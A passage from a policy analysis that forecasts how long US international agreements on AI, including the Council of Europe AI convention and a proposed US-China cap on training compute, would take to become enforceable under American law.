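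The events of 2026 also show the difficulty with Guest's starting point. Guest thought it 90 percent likely that the agreement would require a risk awareness moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60 percent likely that it would also require one among the public. The polls suggest that the American public was close to such a moment, but the president and the speaker of the House plainly were not, so on that reading the four years had not started.

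It is too early to call the alarm of 2026 a failure. After September 11, Congress took a little over nine months to pass the implementing statute. Nine months from the Hugging Face attack in July is April 2027, and nine months from the September warnings is June. Democrats will control both houses by then, and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that they think the speed of AI development demands action. But the 2002 statute had advantages that an AI bill lacks. It carried out treaties that governments had already written, the president had proposed it, and the terrorists it targeted could not lobby against it.

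## Allowing for agreements that skip the Senate

Every wait measured so far depends on a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but most binding agreements that the United States makes do not need one. Nyarko collected 7,966 U.S. agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, and only 5 percent were Article II treaties. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, an extract from a 2026 draft by the American Law Institute, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements for 1939 to 1989, which makes treaties just under 6 percent of the total. By contrast, the United States made 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in its first fifty years under the Constitution.

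The share of agreements that go to the Senate as treaties depends on how many executive agreements a researcher finds. *Rational Treaties* (Yoo 2011) cites Oona Hathaway's count of 375 treaties and 2,744 other agreements between 1980 and 2000, so treaties were 12 percent of the total. Nyarko's list has almost twice as many agreements for those years. On either count, at least seven in eight agreements skipped the Senate, so a forecast based only on the 31 technology treaties would greatly overestimate how long a typical agreement takes to become domestic law.

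The overall share of treaties is still a poor guide to any particular agreement. In Nyarko's data, treaties make up 94 percent of extradition agreements, 20 percent of agreements with several countries and 1 percent of defense agreements. So a forecaster needs to judge which form a president will choose, and then how long agreements in that form have taken.

| Route | What it needs | Example | Days from signature until it bound the US | What makes it enforceable at home |
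|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | Marrakesh Treaty | 2,044 | The treaty itself, a statute or regulations |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house | SALT I Interim Agreement | 130 | The statute that approves it |
| Executive agreement under existing law | No new vote | Specimen sharing with Cameroon | 30 | Statutes already in force |
| Non-binding instrument | Agreement between officials | Helsinki Accords | Never | Nothing, until a statute or regulation follows |

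### Approval by both houses

On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty went to the Senate. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for up to five years, went to both houses of Congress. According to its printed dates, Congress authorized its approval on September 30 and it entered into force on October 3.

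The U.S. Congress (1972) passed a joint resolution, which has the same force as an ordinary statute. The resolution also endorsed parts of a separate declaration in which the two governments promised to avoid military confrontation.

The Interim Agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty both took 130 days to enter into force after signing, so the agreement's wait does not show that this route is quicker. Article VIII of the Interim Agreement, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, required the two governments to accept it at the same moment as they exchanged ratifications of the treaty. Nixon (1972) said in *Remarks at a Ceremony Marking Entry Into Force of the Treaty* that one ceremony brought both into force. The route that needed only majorities was slower in this case, since the joint resolution became law 58 days after the Senate consented to the treaty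 on August 3.

Congress can authorize agreements in advance, approve them afterwards, or require both steps (Congressional Research Service, 2023). It rarely approves them afterwards. Nyarko cites a search by Hathaway that found only a "small handful" of agreements approved this way. For trade agreements, Congress used to combine the two methods under a law called trade promotion authority, which expired in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements*.

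This route's main advantage is that one statute can approve an agreement and write its duties into American law, whereas the Marrakesh Treaty needed a separate bill to implement it. Opponents also have slightly less power to block an agreement, because ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, whereas a treaty needs 67 if every senator is present. But the House gains the power to reject the agreement itself, and the bill faces the same competition for floor time that delays treaties.

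### Joining under existing law: the Minamata Convention

Governments adopted the Minamata Convention, which restricts mercury at every stage from mining to waste, on October 10, 2013. According to the EPA's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*, the United States signed it on November 6 and deposited its acceptance the same day. Acceptance has the same effect as ratification. The United States was the first country to join.

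The administration did not ask Congress to vote on the Minamata Convention because it believed it already had the powers it needed. IISD (2013), a news service on environmental negotiations, reported that the State Department considered existing legislation enough to carry out the convention. Yang (2015), in *The Minamata Convention on Mercury and the Future of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, treats this as the main reason the United States joined so quickly. By Yang's count, the United States had ratified only two other major environmental agreements in the preceding 25 years, one on climate change and one on desertification.

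The United States became bound by the convention 45 months after accepting it, and other governments accounted for the whole wait. The convention needed 50 parties to take effect. The National Law Review (2017) reports that it reached that number in May 2017 and would take effect on August 16. Agreements between two countries don't have to wait for others to join. The health specimen agreement with Cameroon in the table entered into force 30 days after signature and rests on two existing statutes, according to the U.S. State Department's February 2026 report to Congress.

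Lawyers disagree about what to call an agreement like Minamata. No senator or representative voted on it, so it resembles a sole executive agreement, yet the government can carry it out only because Congress had already passed the necessary laws. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) describes a continuing debate over whether a power to implement an agreement implies a power to make it. Agreements that rest on the president's constitutional powers alone are uncommon. The American Law Institute's draft cites a study of 1946 to 1972 that put them at 5.5 percent, compared with 88.3 percent that rested at least partly on statutes and 6.2 percent on earlier treaties.

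Presidents still make agreements on their own authority. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a security agreement with Ukraine and one with Italy on protecting classified information. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements when they settled financial claims against foreign governments, but it has said little about how far the power extends. An agreement made this way gives a federal agency no clear new power over private companies. Under the Minamata Convention, for example, American factories must follow the mercury rules that agencies issue under domestic statutes.

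### Non-binding instruments

Officials can conclude a non-binding instrument without a vote, and it can take effect the same day. A recent example is a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. The United States and China have also used non-binding instruments for AI. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, notes that a government can usually end such a commitment immediately and faces no legal sanction for breaking it.

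A non-binding instrument can take effect quickly when a government already has the power to do what it promised. In March 2025, for example, the United States made an arrangement with El Salvador for transferring people there. But private companies don't have to comply with a commitment between governments until Congress passes a statute or an agency issues a rule. A forecaster estimating when companies will have to comply should therefore use the record of how long statutes and regulations take, counting from the date of the instrument.

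### How much time the other routes save

Yang argues that an executive agreement would be no faster than a treaty if new legislation were necessary. The State Department's practice is to join an agreement only once the government has all the legal powers it needs to comply. A president who skipped the Senate's vote on a treaty would therefore still need both houses to pass the statute.

Congress passed a statute for ten of the technology treaties. If the president had joined each of these ten without the Senate as soon as its statute became law, the median time saved would have been four months, compared with a median wait of about ten years until a treaty was both binding and enforceable. The most time saved would have been 25 months, for the IAEA Additional Protocol. No time would have been saved on the two weapons conventions, because their statutes came after ratification. These rough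 estimates assume that Congress would have passed each statute on the same date anyway. It might have acted sooner without a treaty to debate, or might never have acted without the Senate's consent.

Recent practice suggests that presidents save the quick routes for agreements that fit existing law. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reviews the agreements that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Officials said they did not expect any of these agreements to need a new statute or regulation. The speed of these agreements is therefore weak evidence of how fast a president could act on something that existing law does not cover.

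A forecast can combine the routes in the same way as it combined treaties with and without statutes:

P(t) = w × E(t) + (1 − w) × A(t).

P(t) is the chance that a signed agreement is binding and enforceable by time t, and w is the probability that the president skips the Senate. E(t) is the record for agreements that skip the Senate, and A(t) is the record for treaties. Both records should come from agreements with similar needs for legislation.

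Six of the 18 comparable treaties (33 percent) bound the United States within a year, and I assume that 95 percent of agreements on the quicker routes do so. If an agreement needs no new statute and has an even chance of taking a quicker route (w = 0.5), the forecast chance that it binds the United States within a year is 64 percent, nearly double the treaty figure.

Skipping the Senate matters much less for an agreement that needs a new statute. Based on the 13 technology treaties that needed one, the forecast chance that such an agreement becomes domestic law within five years is 8 percent on either route. Skipping the Senate raises the ten-year chance from 31 to 54 percent, but the eleven-year chance is 62 percent on both routes. Whether existing law covers the agreement's duties matters more than whether the president avoids the Senate.

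### Arms limits need Congress

Federal law narrows the president's choice for arms control agreements. Under *Policy formulation* (2021), section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, the executive branch cannot use a statute to "obligate" the country to cut or limit its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way without an Article II treaty or further legislation. An earlier version of the rule, dating from 1961, applied to the SALT I Interim Agreement, and the joint resolution approving that agreement satisfied it.

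Whether the rule would cover limits on AI training depends on whose training the agreement limits. The definition of arms control in the U.S. Code chapter *Arms Control and Disarmament* refers to armed forces and armaments of all kinds but does not mention software or computing power. A company's general-purpose model is not obviously an armament, so a binding agreement that limited only commercial training would probably fall outside the rule. A non-binding agreement would probably fall outside it too, because it does not "obligate" the country to do anything.

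A cap on all large training runs is harder to classify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model draft, would restrict training by the amount of computation used. For example, it would forbid further training above 10^23 operations for models that existed before the agreement took effect. If such a cap also applied to models that the armed forces train or use, it could limit a significant military capability. A president who accepted it without Congress would then be open to the objection that the law required a treaty or a statute. Breaking Defense, a defense news site, made a similar point in November 2023 about a reported plan for the United States and China to ban AI from autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. It noted that American law arguably prevents a president from accepting that kind of binding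 limit alone.

A court might never settle the question. Courts have tended to dismiss challenges to executive agreements, either because the plaintiffs lacked standing or because judges regarded the dispute as political. Congress would be a more likely check, since it could refuse to fund an agreement or pass the legislation it needs.

The draft would also need legislation because it would give an international body's staff access to the data in monitored training runs and restrict research on better algorithms. The United States needed a statute before foreign inspectors could enter private chemical plants, and access to an AI company's training data poses much the same problem.

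### Powers that already reach AI companies

A president can impose some duties on AI developers without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum, identifies three promising sources of power:

- the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense
- the Export Administration Regulations, which control what foreigners may receive
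- the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency

The memorandum concludes that these could do part of the job, but that a thorough system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation.

Presidents have already used the Defense Production Act and export controls on AI companies. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an order under the act requiring companies to test AI models, and Donald Trump rescinded it in 2025. On June 2, 2026, Trump issued an order creating a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of immediate export controls backed the review.

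That threat was credible. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The administration had reportedly finished the framework for the reviews by early August, about two months after the order, but did not publish it. By comparison, agencies took 9 to 22 months to write the first main rules under the four treaty statutes described earlier.

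Export controls can carry out some promises better than others. They can restrict who may use a finished model, but it is much less clear that they could stop an American company from training one in the United States for its own use. It is also not obvious that they let foreign inspectors see the company's data.

The other powers are on weaker legal ground. A May 2026 article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that courts would probably reject the emergency powers act as a basis for a government review of American companies' models, and that the Defense Production Act is an unstable one. Its judgment is harsher than the institute's, partly because it concerns compulsory review of domestic companies, while the institute was looking for any useful power.

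*Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines lawsuits that could overturn limits on AI development on free speech, administrative law or Fourteenth Amendment grounds. Administrative law is the most obvious danger for a rule issued under an old statute, since a court can strike down a rule the statute does not support. A forecaster should therefore give the quick route a high chance of producing some rule within months, but a much lower chance of producing one that covers the whole agreement and survives a lawsuit or a new president.

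### Whether quicker agreements last

Nyarko estimated how long agreements stay in force, using the same kind of survival analysis as the forecasts of ratification and treating an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. A typical agreement from 1982 had an estimated 15 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement.

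The gap remained after Nyarko allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president and the balance of power in the Senate. It also remained after Nyarko removed the 10% of executive agreements that ended soonest, a rough way to exclude those that presidents had made on their own authority.

These figures need some care because they count an agreement that expires on schedule as ended, just like one that a government abandons. Officials may also write some arrangements as executive agreements because they expect them to be temporary. The estimate's "typical" agreement is a defense agreement with Mexico from Ronald Reagan's presidency, and only 1 percent of defense agreements are treaties.

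The comparison also begins only when an agreement is in force, so it leaves out signed treaties that never took effect. I estimated earlier that the United States eventually ratifies about 73 percent of the technology treaties it signs. If 85 percent of those last three decades, about 62 of every 100 signed treaties would last that long, compared with about 50 of every 100 executive agreements. The treaty's advantage is much smaller on this basis, and it takes decades to appear.

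One explanation for the gap in durability is that presidents use treaties to show that they are serious. Setear, in *The President's Rational Choice of a Treaty's Preratification Pathway*, argues that a president who goes to the legislature risks delay, changes and defeat, and that these risks make the commitment more believable to other governments. The political scientist Lisa Martin made a similar argument. If this is right, the gap should be larger when the president has little support in the Senate, because a treaty then takes more effort. Nyarko found that it was, but only slightly. At any given time, a treaty was about 73 percent less likely to end than an executive agreement when support was low, and 69 percent less likely when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

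Yoo accepts part of this account but expects congressional-executive agreements to last longer than treaties. He argues that winning two thirds of the Senate gives the other side more information before the deal, but that a president finds it harder to end an agreement that Congress has written into a statute. Nyarko's results seem to contradict this, but they cannot really test it because most executive agreements in the data rest on broad permission that Congress gave in advance. Very few had their own approving statute, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did.

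Many lawyers reply that the two forms are interchangeable. According to the American Law Institute's 1987 guide to foreign relations law, the "prevailing view" is that a congressional-executive agreement can replace a treaty in every instance. Hathaway argues that history explains the choice between them better than any rational plan. On this account, human rights agreements became treaties because senators after the Second World War wanted to protect American sovereignty from them. But Nyarko found that 83 percent of human rights agreements were not treaties, which weakens the historical explanation. The 1 percent figure for defense also weakens the idea that presidents reserve treaties for the most important subjects.

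Both sides can be right, because treaties and agreements that skip the Senate can be legally interchangeable without being equally durable. The legal argument means that a president usually has a real choice of form. The evidence on signaling is a reason to expect other governments to press for a treaty when they want a promise to outlast the president who made it. A forecaster asking about 2050 has to consider durability, which matters much less for a forecast about 2028.

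### Finding agreements that the Senate never saw

Estimating the speed of these routes requires a reliable list of agreements, which Congress has struggled for half a century to get. In 1969 a Senate subcommittee began to uncover military agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress every binding agreement, other than treaties, within 60 days of its entry into force. Reports often came late, so Congress withheld money from unreported agreements in fiscal years 1988 and 1989 and again from 2005 to 2007.

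In December 2022 Congress rewrote the act, effective September 2023. The State Department now has to report each agreement twice, in the month after officials conclude it and in the month after it enters into force. It must name the legal authority behind the agreement and any new law needed to carry it out. The act now also covers non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy. The department must publish most texts within 120 days of their taking effect, down from 180.

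The new reports are useful to a forecaster because they give the dates of signature and entry into force, along with the legal basis, but they are incomplete. Hollis notes that 88 of the 311 commitments in GAO's audit were non-binding, which leaves 223 binding agreements. The department reported 90 of the 311 late at one or both stages, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. In one case it told Congress in late March 2025 about an agreement concluded on November 4.

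The department was slower still to publish agreements. GAO estimates that it met the 120-day deadline for 38 percent of binding agreements and 78 percent of non-binding instruments. By July 2025 it had still not published about 23 percent of the binding agreements it was required to publish, although it had reported all of them to Congress by March. Researchers who count published agreements should therefore leave out at least the last year of data, because the most recent months will be undercounted. Hollis, who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, thinks reporting has become worse since the audit period ended.

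Some commitments will never be reported to Congress under the act, because it exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Molly Nixon (2026) writes in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About* that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit. The State Department has reported the understanding on military AI, but the Defense Department could make a similar one under its own authority, and the act would not require a report to Congress.

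## Forecasting AI agreements

By December 2026 the United States had signed one binding treaty about AI, the Council of Europe's AI convention. The convention had gone 27 months without becoming domestic law, so a forecaster can start from the survival curve and adjust. The United States had no AI treaty with China, and a treaty between them capping AI training was only a proposal. Forecasting that treaty means assuming the two governments sign it and estimating how long it would then take to become American law.

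### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a 46-country organization, separate from the European Union, that works to protect human rights and democracy. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, which began in earnest in spring 2023. The convention opened for signature on September 5, 2024, and drew ten signatories that day, including the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom.

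The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention after Albania signed on June 15, 2026. The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced at a meeting of ministers in Moldova on May 15. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed the same totals in late October, and the forecasts below assume they still held in December.

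The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it, according to the British legal magazine Law Gazette. The EU has ratified it but is not a Council member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. Fifteen signatories are Council members. None of them is an EU country, since EU countries have not signed separately.

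Two of the fifteen have shown how slow this can be. On June 23, 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked when the United Kingdom would ratify the convention. The minister gave no date and stressed that the convention leaves governments broad discretion over how to carry it out (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In February 2025, six weeks before it signed, Switzerland decided to ratify. In *Artificial intelligence*, the Swiss Federal Chancellery promised a draft law for public consultation by the end of 2026. By October 2026 OFCOM, the federal communications office, had moved the consultation to spring 2027 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Parliament must still pass the law after that, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028.

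The Budapest convention on cybercrime is the closest precedent for the AI convention, because both are Council of Europe treaties about digital technology and both need five ratifications, including three by Council members, to take effect. The Budapest convention took effect in July 2004, 31 months after it opened, once Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania had ratified it. It had four ratifications when it was as old as the AI convention is now. Small countries that want closer ties with the EU may again go first, and seven of the fifteen eligible signatories are candidates for EU membership. But the AI convention is behind the earlier pace, and its chance of taking effect by the end of 2028 looks no better than even.

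### Why the EU's speed is a poor guide for the United States

The EU ratified 20 months after signing, and only ten of the 31 technology treaties moved faster through the American system. This is weak evidence that AI treaties are quick, because the EU had already done the slow part of the process.

The EU adopted its AI Act on June 13, 2024, twelve weeks before it signed the convention. Hoxtell found that officials knew compliance with the Act would satisfy the convention, and that this knowledge guided their whole approach to the talks. In 2022, when the Act was at a critical stage, the Commission slowed the negotiations until member states gave it a formal mandate in November. When the EU ratified, it declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the Act.

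Only a vote on joining remained. The European Parliament consented on March 11, 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The EU ratified 65 days later, about five years after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. More than half of the 31 technology treaties went from signature to American ratification in less time.

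The United States has recently followed the same order, usually passing the implementing statute a few months before ratification. But it has no general AI statute, so it is roughly where the EU was in 2021. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators wanted to avoid getting ahead of Congress, so they pushed for broad principles and tried to limit the convention to governments' own use of AI.

Each party to the Council of Europe's AI convention must address the risks from private companies, but it can either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose to apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. A future US administration could also choose other measures and argue that existing law is enough, in which case the United States could ratify without a new statute. For the same reason, ratification might give American AI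 companies no new duties.

### The chance that the United States ratifies

The convention has almost certainly not reached the Senate. Presidents took 1.8 years on average to send a signed treaty to the Senate, and Joe Biden left office 137 days after the signature. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list shows no treaty on any subject from Donald Trump between his return to office and August 2026.

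A forecast for the AI convention can start with treaties that had waited as long for ratification. Of the 16 technology treaties that the United States signed from 1990 onward, 15 were still unratified after 27 months, the convention's current age. The United States had ratified five of those 15 (33 percent) by the age the convention will reach at the end of 2030, and nine (60 percent) by the age it will reach at the end of 2035.

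Those figures are too high for this treaty because they assume continued progress toward ratification. Trump's term runs until January 20, 2029, and nothing suggests that he will send the treaty to the Senate. The simplest correction is to stop counting months until a president who supports the convention takes office, then resume from 27. A supporter who took office that day would have 23 months before the end of 2030, which would bring the count to 50. The United States had ratified only two of the 15 treaties by that point.

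| When a supporter becomes president | Chance | Ratified by end of 2030 | Ratified by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 50% | 13% | 33% |
| January 2033 | 25% | 0% | 27% |
| Neither | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 7% | 23% |

The chances in the second column give each party an even chance of winning each election, which is about the best anyone can do for the 2028 election two years ahead. They also assume that support depends only on which party wins. That is reasonable for a convention that a Democratic administration negotiated and signed, although a Democratic president might well have other priorities.

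About 9 percent of signed treaties never reach the Senate because presidents don't send them, which lowers the totals to 6 and 21 percent. But a president who supports the agreement might join it without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with the Minamata Convention. This possibility adds about two points at each date, so the forecast for ratification is 8 percent by the end of 2030 and 23 percent by the end of 2035.

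The 13 percent estimate for 2030 rests on two successes in 15 cases, and the method used earlier gives it a range of 4 to 38 percent. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 51.4 months and missed the cutoff by one month. Counting it would raise the estimate to 20 percent. The multipliers for committee chairs and party strength don't make the estimate more reliable, because the AI convention is waiting for a president to act.

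The United States ratified the Budapest convention 58 months after signing it, but that may be a poor guide to the AI convention. George W. Bush's administration signed the Budapest convention, sent it to the Senate and ratified it, whereas the administration that signed the AI convention left office within five months.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on September 26, 2026 that they would set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that they planned an AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes analysts who valued the working groups, though the summit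 produced no major breakthroughs.

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, but neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

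| Understanding | Announced | Likely legal status | Effect on American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | September 26, 2026 | Non-binding | None |
| Military crisis memorandum | September 26, 2026, signature to follow | Probably non-binding | None |
| Human control of military AI | November 2026 | Non-binding | None directly |

The governments announced the incident channel in separate summit statements, as they usually do with political commitments. All three understandings concern what officials and armed forces do, so each president can carry out or drop them without Congress. None of them limits the training of AI models.

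The State Department's reports to Congress could clarify the agreements' legal status. If they list the incident channel as a binding agreement, the table will need correcting. The military memorandum may never appear in them, because it may fall under the exemption for the Defense Department.

The incident channel is weak evidence that a cap on AI training is near. Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, less than seven weeks before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but the test ban talks were already eight years old. The United States and China agreed on a hotline in 1998, and no treaty limiting their weapons followed.

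Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators wanted more from the September summit. The day before it began, they wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using the most advanced models. They also asked for technical means of checking that each side complied, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Seventeen senators is half the number who proposed a partial test ban in May 1963, and about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty may need.

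### A treaty that caps AI training

The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with an executive council that other powerful states could join later.

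The draft measures training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations. It would ban new runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies have already trained models above the proposed limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

The coalition would also have to know where the chips are. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip) or their equivalent outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to universities and small companies as well as the largest developers. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored chips.

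| Provision | Existing American power to impose it |
|---|---|
| No new training above 10^24 operations | Doubtful for training inside the country |
| Approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Perhaps for reporting, doubtful for approval |
| Chip clusters above the limit only in monitored sites | None clear |
| Physical access for inspectors | Government sites only |
| Restrictions on some AI research | None clear, and open to a free speech challenge |
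| Export controls on chips | Already in use |

Most of these provisions would need a statute, so this treaty belongs with the 13 technology treaties that needed one, which were slow to become domestic law. Its drafters concede that the political will does not yet exist. They also list drawbacks that opponents would raise in the Senate: the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

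Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight sets of agreements on arms and the environment and found none that sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most cover only withdrawal by a single country. For a cap on training compute, Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely resume. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

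A fixed term might persuade some cautious senators to support an agreement, as a ten-year exit clause might have done for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. But with a four-month notice period, either country could sign and then withdraw before the first date in the forecast below. A forecaster should record withdrawal as a separate outcome, as with SALT II.

### The weighted forecast

Suppose the two governments have just signed an agreement like this one. The question is whether a federal agency or court can penalize an American company for training a model above the cap. That is a narrower test than full compliance, because it leaves out the inspections and the chip registry. The chance that it happens within a time t is

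P(t) = Σ w × F(t).

Here w is the probability that the president chooses a given route, F(t) is the probability that the route produces an enforceable cap by time t, and Σ means adding the products for all routes.

| Route | Weight (w) | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty with a statute | 0.40 | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 0.25 | 5% | 20% | 35% |
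| Executive agreement under existing law | 0.20 | 22% | 25% | 35% |
| Non-binding instrument | 0.15 | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| Weighted total, P(t) | 1.00 | 8% | 15% | 26% |

At five years, for example, the sum is 0.40 × 20 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.20 × 35 + 0.15 × 18, or about 26 percent.

The probability of an Article II treaty is 0.40. Of the ten American agreements with Moscow in this record that limited weapons or nuclear tests, nine were Article II treaties. China would also have reason to want the form that has tended to last longest. The probability is far below nine tenths because the Senate now approves so few treaties and Congress would have to pass a statute anyway.

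The chances for this route are based on 15 agreements that needed a statute. Thirteen are the technology treaties. The other two are the terrorism conventions that Congress implemented after September 11, 2001, included because governments would sign a cap like this only under similar alarm. Congress passed none of the 15 statutes within six months, one within two years, and three within five years. The 2 percent chance at six months is a token allowance for an emergency.

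A **congressional-executive agreement** has a weight of 0.25. It needs only one bill, which would also satisfy the federal law on arms limits. The weight is no higher because Congress has rarely approved agreements this way outside trade.

Signed agreements that need a law from Congress have a mixed record. Congress passed the law for the North American Free Trade Agreement about 12 months after the signing, but under rules that guaranteed a vote. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, another trade agreement, in 2016 and withdrew a year later without any vote in Congress. AI agreements have no guaranteed vote, so a 20 percent chance of passage within two years and 35 percent within five seem about as high as the evidence allows.

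**Executive agreement under existing law, 0.20.** This route would appeal to a president in a hurry, but the government mostly lacks the powers that the provisions above require. The estimate depends on a further guess, a 25 percent chance that the government can lawfully use existing powers to stop an American company from training a model in the United States. If it can, the route has an 80 percent chance of producing a cap that survives in court. Otherwise, the president has to wait for a statute, and the chances fall to those of the Article II route.

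A **non-binding instrument** gets a weight of 0.15 for a cap with foreign inspectors, because neither government would open its data centers in return for a promise the other could drop at any time. The weight would be much larger for an ordinary agreement, since Washington and Beijing have used this form for every understanding on AI so far. An administration would also have less reason to impose rules on companies to carry out a non-binding promise, so the chance that it would do so is half that under an executive agreement.

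### Which assumption matters most

| Change to the forecast | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 15% | 26% |
| Existing powers certainly cannot impose the cap | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| Existing powers certainly can | 24% | 30% | 39% |
| Congress half as likely to pass a statute | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Congress twice as likely | 10% | 24% | 47% |
| Weights of the Article II and executive routes swapped | 12% | 18% | 29% |

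For the first two years, the forecast depends most on whether existing law applies to AI training inside the United States. That question alone moves the six-month forecast from 3 to 24 percent. By five years, Congress's willingness to legislate matters more, moving the forecast from 16 to 47 percent. The choice of legal route, which lawyers argue about most, shifts the forecast by only three or four percentage points at any date.

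A change before signature would matter more than any of these. If Congress had already passed a law regulating large training runs, and an agency had working rules under it, officials might only have to lower a limit. The EU put domestic law first with its AI Act, as the United States did with the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants. If every binding route had an 80 percent chance and the non-binding route a 40 percent chance, the forecast would be 74 percent even after six months.

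### Comparison with other forecasts

Guest gave a similar agreement a 70 percent chance of being completely in force or mostly followed informally within six months of signature. The 8 percent above covers only legal enforcement, so both numbers can be right. But if 8 percent is about right, informal compliance must account for at least 62 of Guest's 70 percentage points.

Informal compliance is plausible for the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to push Anthropic into withdrawing models, and it could threaten developers again. Informal compliance is less plausible for a rule covering every cluster of more than 16 chips, because many of the owners have no relationship with the White House. A 50 percent chance that the agreement is mostly followed after six months seems more realistic than 70 percent.

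Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many forecasters, has a question titled *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In August 2025, the combined forecast was a 17 percent chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty by 2030, 25 percent by 2035 and 42 percent by 2040. An agreement that only required them to share information about large models might count, even if it set no cap and required no new American law.

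The Metaculus forecasts also start from today's world, whereas the weighted forecast assumes that the governments have already signed. Comparing them requires the probability of a signature. Guest's figures imply roughly 20 percent within four years of a moment of great alarm, if advocates campaign hard. Multiplying that by the 15 percent chance of an enforceable cap two years after signing gives 3 percent. A forecaster who accepted the 17 percent for 2030 should still give a much lower figure for a cap that binds American companies.

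The three Metaculus forecasts form an odd series, rising by 8 points between 2030 and 2035 and by 17 points between 2035 and 2040. Forecasters may expect governments to act only when AI is far more powerful, but low participation on the later dates could produce the same pattern. The forecasts also predate the Hugging Face attack and both summits of 2026, so they need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

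### Events that should change the forecasts

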